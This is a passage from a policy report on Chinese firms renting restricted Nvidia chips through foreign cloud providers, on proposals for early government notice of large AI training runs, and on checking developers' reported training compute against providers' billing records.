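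Aivres also supplied the racks for a smaller deal in Indonesia. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented 32 racks with 2,304 Blackwell chips from the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Indosat bought the racks, for about $100 million, only after Aivres had found INF as a customer and INF had signed. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025, and lawyers considered the deal legal.

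INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen, so a form that asked only for the nationality of individual owners might have raised no concern. A question about headquarters would have shown that the company is based in Shanghai. Qi also heads an AI institute at Fudan University, whose representatives reportedly joined the negotiations, although only INF signed the contract. To find out whether Fudan's researchers also used the chips, Indosat would have to check who was logging in, because the contract would not show it.

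Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, the seller, according to PC Gamer's summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation. This matters because the November 2026 rule relies on suppliers like Aivres to question data centres about their customers. A supplier that recruits the Chinese customer itself already knows who the customer is, and has a $100 million incentive not to disclose it.

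### Rentals through another company

Tencent rented chips from Datasection, a Japanese firm that moved from marketing software into AI data centres, through a Tokyo intermediary called NowNaw. Datasection bought 5,000 Nvidia B200s for a site near Osaka and ordered 10,000 of the newer B300s for Sydney. Most of those first 15,000 chips were for Tencent, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Datasection spoke publicly only of a "major customer", and when asked about Tencent its chief executive replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reported.

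A check of the contract alone might have found only a Tokyo company, but NowNaw's client list would have shown Tencent's name. Datasection evidently knew that China was involved, because it kept the right to cancel if US rules on dealing with China changed.

BIS now says that its 2023 rule always covered uses like the one at Osaka, where Tencent was reportedly the only customer for the chips. But the parties all said they were complying with the law, and Datasection said that the Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. If all of this is right, Datasection broke the rule with the approval of the department that enforces it, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's claim.

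Chinese universities and institutes have used Chinese resellers to get US cloud services. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* reported that Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents in 2024 and found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS), which they accessed through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with A100 and H100 chips through a firm called Yunda Technology. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, budgeted 184,000 yuan for AWS but said it never made the purchase. This kind of cloud access did not violate US rules.

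The resellers were Chinese, so AWS could tell from their names alone that it was serving China, but it would have needed their client lists to know which university was using the chips. Knowing the end user matters most when it is on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. In March 2024 an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100 chips each. A computing centre in Hefei had won the tender by April, and in May the US put the university on the list. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider. If it was American, its customer records might have shown a Hefei company renting 4,000 chips, without mentioning the university.

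Reuters found all this in documents the buyers had posted online. A screening team could easily search the same databases, and it would learn things the reseller had no reason to volunteer.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the most complicated of the known cases. The Singapore company emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, and committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which drew on a *New York Times* investigation. Nvidia told the newspaper that Megaspeed was wholly owned by a company headquartered outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. If that was correct, a supplier that checked only Megaspeed's owners would have approved it.

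Megaspeed's link to China is through a customer. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets as security to a Singapore company called Apex Enterprise Solutions. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* used company records to trace Apex to a Cayman Islands parent and then to Alibaba Group Holding. Alibaba is also incorporated in the Caymans, so anyone who recorded only the country of incorporation would have missed the link to China. They would have found it by also asking where Alibaba has its headquarters.

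Business records that Reuters reviewed show $13.3 billion of deals, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. The records include a $1.52 billion order involving Apex for 440 Blackwell systems, or about $3.5 million a system. That is close to what Indosat paid for each 72-chip rack. If these were similar racks, the order covered nearly 32,000 chips.

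Even these records do not show who used the computing, or whether anyone in China did. Apex described its business as procurement, so it could have been buying for Alibaba's engineers, for Alibaba's cloud customers in Southeast Asia, or for both. Only log-in and usage data could show who the users were. The building owners would know even less, because Speedmatrix was their tenant and ran its own machines.

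None of the investigations has publicly established wrongdoing by Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, who led it at the time. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, but the authorities had disclosed no charges as of 17 November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. On 23 November, the US blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over concerns that equipment could reach unauthorised users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions, according to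 HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*.

Much of the suspicion concerns smuggling, which customer screening cannot detect. Singapore suspects false declarations about where servers were going. Malaysia is checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips without the permits Malaysia has required since July 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that the hardware left the country.

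Bloomberg found a Blackwell rack in a Shanghai data centre tied to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that a Chinese company had offered the rack as security for a loan, and that the filing gave the rack's serial number. How the rack reached Shanghai remains unclear. Counting racks might have revealed that one was missing, but ownership records for every cloud customer in Malaysia would not have.

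### How far the cases exceed the threshold

Measured against the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, the reported rentals look like this:

| Customer and provider | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | Record that would identify the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Oracle | About 100,000 | About 130, if they are H100s | Contract |
| ByteDance, Aolani | About 36,000 B200s | 108 | Contract |
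| Apex, Megaspeed | About 32,000, if the systems are racks | About 95 | Contract, then company registers |
| Tencent, Datasection (Osaka only) | 5,000 B200s | 15 | Intermediary's client list |
| INF Tech, Indosat | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 7 | Contract |
| University of Science and Technology of China, unknown provider | 4,000 A100s | 1.7 | Reseller's client list |
| Shenzhen University, AWS | Eight for ten weeks, at $2 per chip-hour | 0.01 | Reseller's client list |

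The largest deals exceed the threshold by so much that its exact level hardly matters for them. A threshold ten times higher would still have covered Tencent, ByteDance and Apex. Oracle's chips are spread over several sites, which count together only if they are linked, but even a tenth of the chips would be 13 times the threshold. The low threshold matters for customers the size of INF, and BIS has to decide whether screening them is worth the paperwork.

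In most of the big cases, the provider could have identified the customer just by reading its own contract and asking where the customer's parent company had its headquarters. Before November, most providers had no duty to ask. Tracing ownership will matter more now, because the rule gives Chinese companies a new reason to hide who owns them.

### How sellers responded

Nvidia had already begun to limit Chinese rentals before the rule appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Nvidia verbally told cloud partners that most of their business must be non-Chinese, a requirement that applied worldwide but exempted existing leases. Nvidia also required Southeast Asian providers seeking to become official partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system.

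After the rule came out, chip sellers went much further. They told specialist AI cloud companies, or "neoclouds", that they would sell them nothing if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that server makers including Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia was holding up their orders. Lenders also froze $480 million for a data centre that Aolani was building in Malaysia and delayed $488 million for another ByteDance project there, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии*.

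BIS lets a data centre rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, but these sellers would not allow any. Their caution makes commercial sense, because a seller cannot easily check whether a data centre has rented out 700 chips or 7,000, faces penalties if it guesses wrong, and can find another buyer. But a blanket refusal makes screening harder. A small Chinese company that gives its real name now gets the same answer as one caught lying, so it has less reason to be honest. A start-up that wants 200 chips might try to rent them through a shell company, though Tencent could hardly hide 100,000 that way.

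Chips meant for Chinese customers soon came up for resale. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that the new rules had directly caused an increase in offers and that sellers had discussed deals for thousands of B300s, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* cited an index showing that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19, about 7 per cent. One index over a few weeks is weak evidence, and investors had other worries about the AI boom. But if nobody else had wanted the chips, the price would have fallen much further. UA.News' *Nvidia sellers seek buyers after US restrictions on China* reported that Nvidia's acting chief executive said on 17 November that demand still far exceeded supply.

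### Where refused customers go

Egan and Heim's worry about losing business to foreign rivals applies to chipmakers as well as cloud companies, because Chinese chipmakers could gain customers and the money to improve. According to ServerNews, Alibaba told investors that its own chips would supply a growing share of its computing and gradually reduce its dependence on foreign capacity. It plans to mass-produce a new chip in 2027 that it claims has three times the performance of its predecessor. The Irish Times reported that DeepSeek was already training in China in 2025, with a team of Huawei engineers at its offices.

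For now, though, Chinese chipmakers cannot take on many more customers. Tom's Hardware put China's supply of AI chips for 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about a million made abroad, against demand of well over 5 million that could more than double in 2027. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, a developer that loses its lease in Malaysia can get more Huawei chips only by outbidding another Chinese company, so total Chinese computing still falls. Higher prices will encourage Huawei to build more factories, but building them takes years.

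The length of the delay depends on how much computing China rents. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If China's total capacity doubles every year, losing a quarter of it without replacement would set China back about five months, and losing a third would set it back about seven. The delay will be shorter if BIS grants licences or customers find other sites. It could be longer for the most advanced training, because Chinese companies prefer Nvidia chips for training and increasingly use domestic ones to run finished models.

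A delay of this length is useful if the US uses the time, or if a few months' lead matters militarily. It becomes less useful each year as Chinese chip supply grows. The rule also leaves BIS with less information. Alibaba has just opened its sixth data-centre site in Malaysia, and if it fills such sites with its own chips, no American supplier will be in a position to ask who uses them.

Few providers outside US reach can offer anything comparable today. The White House says Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used Blackwell chips in Thailand. Moonshot has looked for at least 8,000 more in Europe, but the November rule applies there too. Tencent has an easier option because Oracle could rent it chips in the United States, where the rule does not apply.

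Smuggling is the more worrying alternative because nobody outside China can meter or switch off a smuggled rack there. Shortly before the rule, a B300 rack that cost about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's earlier restrictions on who could buy its chips in Asia had encouraged Chinese companies to lease chips instead of smuggling them. Closing off leases could encourage smuggling again.

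## Giving governments early notice of large training runs

Early notice of a large training run would give officials time to prepare before a powerful model exists. With several months' warning, a government could design tests for the model, help software companies fix flaws it might exploit, or start work on new rules. Early notice matters as much for a trusted American company as for a foreign one because, unlike export screening, it depends on what the customer is about to build and not on who the customer is.

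Testers might adapt an existing test of a model's hacking ability in weeks, but developing a trustworthy test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons could take many months, and legislation often takes years. Two weeks' notice before a model's release would therefore be somewhat useful to testers but would hardly help lawmakers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* makes a similar case for lead time. Once someone discovers that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer could restrict access, and governments could tighten export controls or help companies use the ability for defence. But that system starts from test results, so the model must already exist. Notice of a training run comes earlier, but it gives officials only the run's rough size and timing, and nothing about what the model will be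 able to do.

METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked the US government in its comments on the AI Action Plan to prepare to require reports of training runs if future circumstances warranted them.

### From reservation to release

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 145,000 rented H100s. The run takes 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation and costs about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developer signs the contract six months before training starts. After the main run, it spends 90 days refining the model, testing it and using it internally before releasing it. The intervals are invented, but the order of events is typical.

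| Day | Event | What the provider can report | What only the developer knows | Days until release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −180 | Developer reserves the chips | Customer, number of chips, dates | What the chips are for | 370 |
| 0 | Training starts | That the chips are busy, and perhaps that the job looks like training | Planned size and design of the model | 190 |
| 2 | Run passes 10^25 FLOP | An upper limit, from billing records | The actual total | 188 |
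| 20 | Run passes 10^26 FLOP | An upper limit, from billing records | The actual total | 170 |
| 100 | Main training run ends | A change in how the machines are working | Whether the model is ready, and early test results | 90 |
| 190 | Developer releases the model | Nothing that isn't public | Unpublished test results | 0 |

The reservation is the provider's best signal, giving more than a year's warning and already appearing in its sales records. Once training starts, the provider's information is less exact. The chips would need about eight days at full utilisation to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the provider could be confident during the first week that the run had not passed that threshold, but by day 20 it would know only that the run might have.

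The provider knows least during the 90 days before release, which may be when officials most want information. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that models in internal use can reach dangerous levels of capability before the public has access to them. A rule that requires notice only at release would not cover that period.

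### Who would report, and when

Lawmakers, regulators and advocates have produced several reporting designs, and most put the duty on the developer.

| Design | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, January 2024 (not in force) | A deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious cyber use | Compute provider | Commerce Department | 15 days, or 30 for customers of foreign resellers |
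| US proposal, September 2024 (not in force) | A run above 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, now or planned within six months | Developer or cluster owner | BIS | Quarterly |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, reached or foreseen | Developer | European Commission | Two weeks |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Release of a model above 10^26 FLOP; risks from internal use; safety incidents | Developer | The public; Office of Emergency Services | At release; every three months; 15 days |
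| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Release of a model above 10^26 FLOP; safety incidents | Developer | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | At release; 72 hours |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, August 2026 (proposal) | Use of AI in research, by developers above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year in training | Developer | Federal regulator | Quarterly; four business days after a major change |

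The January 2024 proposal could have produced the earliest notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted providers to report when they knew that they "will engage or have engaged" in a deal that could let a foreign person train such a model, so a signed reservation could trigger a report. In the example, the report would arrive 165 days before training began, if the provider knew what the chips were for.

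At a minimum, each report had to identify the foreign customer and state that a qualifying training run existed. The draft rule also required the expected start and finish dates and an estimate of the computing involved, which a provider would normally have to get from the customer. Foreign resellers would report their own customers' runs to the US provider, which would pass the reports on. A provider would have to stop supplying any reseller that refused.

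The rule left the Commerce Secretary to define which models counted and to update the definition as technology changed. Until the Secretary did so, under President Biden's 2023 order, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and used a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s in the 16-bit format. A developer could avoid the definition by training on 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which is enough for 10^26 FLOP, because the cluster would be far too slow to meet the speed threshold.

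BIS's proposal of September 2024 covered American developers, which the January proposal had left out. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government require information from industry. Each quarter, companies would tell BIS about qualifying runs and clusters, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about topics such as security and safety tests, and companies would have 30 days to answer. Because notices would be due two weeks after the end of each quarter, BIS would learn of the example run between 75 and 165 days before it started.

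The proposal also covered owners of large clusters, who might be cloud companies. From their reports, BIS would learn that a cluster existed but not who was renting it. Combining the two 2024 proposals would have filled that gap for foreign customers. BIS had not finalised the September rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. Federal law still contained no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour in September 2026, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

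The EU's AI Act does require notice of training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold, because they have to allocate computing well in advance. The example run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its second day, so the latest possible deadline would be day 16. A developer with a firm plan would have to notify earlier.

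A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though the developer can use its notice to argue that it does not. The Commission can demand further information. The duty to give notice applies only to developers that put models on the European market, so it does not cover a company that trains a model purely for customers elsewhere. The compute provider has no part in the process.

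California and New York settled for getting information later. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries could reveal the example model during its 90 days inside the company, though the law doesn't require an announcement when training begins. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One such choice is how much detail about new models to expect in the summaries.

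New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires faster reports of safety incidents. It takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules by the lawyer Tam. The survey also lists several bipartisan federal bills that have not become law. New York will require large developers to register, so officials will know which companies to watch, but they will still have to ask what each one is training.

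### Notice that AI is building AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published the newest proposal, a framework under which major developers would disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). It appeared while a federal task force was working out the government's relationship with AI developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

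The group had described such a duty in detail in August. Its blueprint is modeled on the rules for publicly traded companies, which file quarterly accounts and announce important events within days. Developers would report the share of their computing that went to autonomous AI work in each category of research, and how much of that work a human had reviewed. Estimates that are harder to audit, such as how many researcher-hours AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. The filings would be confidential, with public summaries limited to safety and oversight.

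Such reports could show that new models were about to arrive faster. If AI systems cut the research time between large runs from a year to three months, a government that relied on notices of individual runs would have less time to respond to each. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes disagreement about whether today's use of AI in research is the start of a self-improving loop or something more mundane. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that mandatory disclosure would produce evidence on this question that developers currently have reasons to keep private.

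A compute provider could contribute little to these reports. It can't see whether a person or an AI agent started a job, though it could confirm how much computing the developer used in total.

Federal officials have so far concentrated on accidents and attacks. The task force's early-warning work covers "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House summary quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the group was considering mandatory incident reports and had 120 days from early October to make recommendations. In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models before release, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the text. Democrats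 will control both houses of Congress from January, though Lau and colleagues found it unclear what the party would do about AI.

### What a reservation leaves out

A provider can't tell from a contract for 145,000 chips whether the customer will use them to train a model or to answer users' questions, and a large developer can move chips between the two jobs from week to week. The provider could ask the customer to declare the intended use when they sign the contract, but it couldn't check the declaration against how the chips were being used until the work began. By then, about half of the example's 370 days of warning would have passed.

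Long leases cause a different problem, because one lease can cover many training runs, while a notice based on the reservation would arrive only once, before the first run. If the 100,000 chips in Tencent's reported five-year lease from Oracle are H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform more than 60 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another. To get notice of each run, a government would have to get it from the developer or make the provider monitor the machines throughout the lease.

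A developer can also start a run at one provider and finish it at another. If the reporting threshold were 10^26 FLOP and each provider supplied 6 × 10^25, neither would have to report the run, even though its total compute would exceed the threshold.

Egan and Heim propose that providers work with one another and with the government to prevent this kind of evasion. Competitors that share information about customers might break competition law, so Egan and Heim also ask for official guidance on what providers may share. It would be simpler for each provider to report separately to one agency, which would add up the totals. For this to work, the threshold at which providers report a customer would have to be lower than the threshold for the developer's duties. If providers reported every customer that used at least 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide a run of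 10^26 FLOP. The agency would also need to recognise the same customer under different company names, so the scheme would still depend on ownership checks.

No arrangement among providers would cover developers that train on their own chips. This gap matters because the most advanced AI research was taking place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them, as Heim and colleagues observed in 2024.

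### A weakening measure of capability

Almost all of these designs rely on training compute because it is one of the few facts about a model that a developer can know before the model exists. It was also a reasonable guide to ability as long as developers improved their models mainly by making the first phase of training larger, but the connection between compute and ability has since weakened.

One cause is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation calls compute an imperfect proxy. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP to acquire some dangerous ability in 2026, and that amount halves every year, a model in 2030 would need about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

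The largest training runs keep growing. Egan and Heim cite research showing that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and they want the government to reassess its threshold regularly. A single threshold can't serve two different purposes for long, because an agency that wants to hear only about the most advanced models must raise it as runs grow, while one that worries about a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, must lower it as training becomes more efficient.

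Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say when a notice is due, because developers can add it in stages over months after the initial training. SB 53 counts this later training towards the total, and the European rules also count work that improves a model before release. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds three rounds of reinforcement learning at 10^25 each. The total passes 10^26 in the third round, but the largest gain in ability might have come in the first, when the company had no duty to tell anyone. A provider would have trouble noticing any of the rounds, because much of the work looks like serving users.

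Using more computing to run a finished model can also make it more capable. A model that spends an hour on a problem may solve what it couldn't solve in a minute, and a thousand copies can divide up a task. This computing doesn't count toward the training total, so it would not trigger a notice under any rule based on that total. Egan and Heim left the computing used to run models out of their scheme, though they thought it might become a policy tool later.

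This last change strengthens the case for reports from providers. If running models on a vast scale also creates risks, an agency has reason to know about a chip reservation whether the customer plans to train models or run them. That would answer the usual objection, that the chips might be for running models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. A capability-based definition is sensible for deciding which finished models need safeguards, but it can't replace compute as a trigger for advance notice, because nobody can test a model before it's trained.

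Tests of company size are a better supplement. California's $500 million revenue test is easy to apply, but a well-funded new company with no customers could train a very large model without meeting it. The blueprint's test of $100 million in annual training costs would cover that company. It would add little to the compute threshold at first, because a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is enough to meet the spending test. If that price fell by 30 per cent, the spending test would begin to exempt companies whose only large run was just above the threshold.

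### Asking the developer

Most of these weaknesses matter less if a notice only has to prompt officials to ask questions. An official who learns that a company has reserved 145,000 chips can ask whether it plans to train a model, how large the run will be, when it will finish and what tests the company will run. If the company says the chips will serve users, the mistake has taken only one conversation to correct. A phone call could also resolve most of a job classifier's false flags.

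This reply is convincing about false alarms, but it doesn't help with missed runs, since an official can't ask about a reservation or a run that nobody reported. A provider's notice also adds little for famous developers, because governments already know which companies are likely to train the largest models and could require them to announce their plans, as BIS proposed in September 2024. The notice is most valuable when the customer is unfamiliar, such as a foreign company or a new one that has quietly raised a lot of money. So a rule could put the main duty on developers and have providers report large reservations by customers that have not registered as developers.

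The developer must also be legally required to answer the government's questions. The European Commission can require answers, but an American official who learned of a run today would in most cases depend on the developer choosing to answer, and a developer abroad might ignore the question.

Finally, the government needs staff who can act on early notice. The US centre that assesses new AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That would pay for about 7 per cent of the chip rental for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. With these resources, it probably couldn't develop a new biological-weapons test for each large model, even with a year's notice.

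## Checking developers' reported compute against provider records

Checking reported compute matters most for training runs near a threshold where legal duties begin, because a developer just above it could avoid those duties by reporting a slightly smaller run. In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. A company that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could escape these duties by leaving out a tenth of its total, but one that used 5 × 10^25 would have to hide four-fifths, which would be far harder to explain.

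A developer near the threshold may not need to lie to report a total below it. Estimating training compute involves many judgements about what to include, and the developer can settle each doubtful one in its own favour. An official who has only the developer's total can't see those choices. A compute provider's billing records would give the official a second figure to compare with the developer's.

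### Third-party reports in tax

Income tax offers the best measurements of how a second report affects misreporting. US employers report wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can compare the employer's figure with the employee's tax return. The IRS has no second report for much of a self-employed plumber's income. MY-CPE's *What's Driving the IRS Tax Gap in 2022*, an article for accountants, gives the IRS's estimates of misreporting as 1 per cent for wages and 55 per cent for non-farm sole proprietors' income.

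The wage figure covers 2014 to 2016, according to *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* by CRFB, a US budget think tank. The IRS based its projections for 2022 largely on audits from the same years, so they are not new evidence about taxpayers' behaviour. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* reports that individuals underreport $381 billion of tax in those projections, 47 per cent of it from income with little or no third-party reporting.

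The difference between 1 and 55 per cent overstates what third-party reporting achieves by itself, because employers also withhold tax from wages. The IRS finds that compliance is higher when a third party reports the income, and higher still when it also withholds the tax. Sole proprietors also have more opportunities to misreport, since they can take cash and exaggerate their expenses.

Compute records would also be harder to match than wage records. An employer and an employee both report the same wages in dollars. A compute provider would report chip-hours, while the developer declares the FLOP that went into one model, so two accurate reports can differ widely. Employers also have a reason to report wages in full, because they can deduct them from taxable profit. A compute provider gains nothing by reporting a large customer and might lose that customer's business. The IRS can learn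 what innocent mismatches look like from millions of tax returns, while a regulator of AI developers would have very few cases.

The tax figures are good evidence that people misreport less when someone else reports too, but they don't show how much less AI developers would misreport. Developers that own their chips would still have no cloud provider reporting their compute.

### Comparing the two reports

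No EU or US law currently requires a routine comparison of developers' reports with providers' records. One could work as follows:

1. The developer declares the model's total training compute, how it calculated the total, the dates of the work and every company that supplied chips.
2. Each compute provider declares the type of chip that the developer rented, the number of chip-hours and the dates.
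3. The authority converts the chip-hours into FLOP, using the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, and adds up the results across providers.
4. If the sum is well above the declaration, or on the other side of the threshold, the authority asks the developer to explain the gap.

The authority has to avoid counting the same hours twice when it adds up the totals. If a data-centre firm and its reseller both report the same 5 million chip-hours, the developer will appear to have used 10 million. Each company should name its immediate customer so that the authority can remove the duplicate.

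The most detailed recent research on this kind of accounting comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre. They recommend that developers estimate their compute in two ways. One uses hardware, with the same multiplication of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation that an authority would apply to billing records. The other uses the design of the model:

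FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A calculation that allows for details such as the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more.

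The two methods usually agree less closely than that. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the methods differed by up to a factor of two, and a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates found a difference of about 1.4 times. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch of more than ten times as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. That test would catch a developer that grossly underreported a very large run. But a company with a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could report just under a third of its compute and fall below the European threshold, with a mismatch of only about three times.

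### What the European Commission counts

A comparison also requires an agreed definition of training compute. The EU's definition is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, the European Commission (2025) wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it lists several exceptions:

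| Work | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that the developer keeps private, including samples it throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly available | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
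| Testing the model's abilities and safety | No |
| Training a "parent" model from whose outputs this model learns (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The compute provider bills for all of this work, so under each exception a developer can lawfully use more chip-hours than its declaration implies. Distillation can produce an especially large gap. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model that it keeps off the European market, and 6 × 10^24 to train a smaller model that learns from it. The provider's records would show 3.6 × 10^25, six times the correct figure for the model on sale.

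Merging can also cause the opposite gap, where the provider's records show less compute than the developer honestly declares. A developer that starts from an existing model's parameters has to count the compute that went into them, but those chip-hours may have been billed to another company.

Erben and colleagues would count some compute differently from the Commission. They would leave out the compute used to generate reusable training data, because a developer could buy the same data from another company without counting any compute. The Commission's rule does favour buyers if the data is public, but leaving out the compute used to generate private data would exempt a growing part of the work that makes models better. For a model assembled from ten others, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten. The Commission's rule seems to require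 adding up all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

More generally, they warn that regulators can't use chip measurements to separate work that counts from work that doesn't when both run on the same machine. They advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques, although their own proposal excludes some. A regulator that keeps the exclusions could reduce the problem by requiring developers near the threshold to label each job when they start it.

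The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate their compute if they document their assumptions and believe the true figure is within 30 per cent of the one they report. That margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training ends. But a developer that used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, could report 8 × 10^24, which is below it, and still be within the margin.

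### A gap of nine million chip-hours

Suppose a developer does declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP, while its only compute provider records 9 million H100-hours. That is the equivalent of 3,750 chips running for 100 days, and it would cost about $18 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hours convert to 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 60 per cent more than the developer declared and above the threshold. Several accounts would fit the same bill:

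| What happened | Utilisation | Share of hours that counts | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the hours went into the model at a typical speed | 40% | 100% | 1.28 × 10^25 |
| All the hours went into the model, but the chips ran slowly | 25% | 100% | 8 × 10^24 |
| Experiments took 38% of the hours | 40% | 62% | 8 × 10^24 |
| The developer trained in the faster 8-bit format | 25% | 100% | 1.6 × 10^25 |

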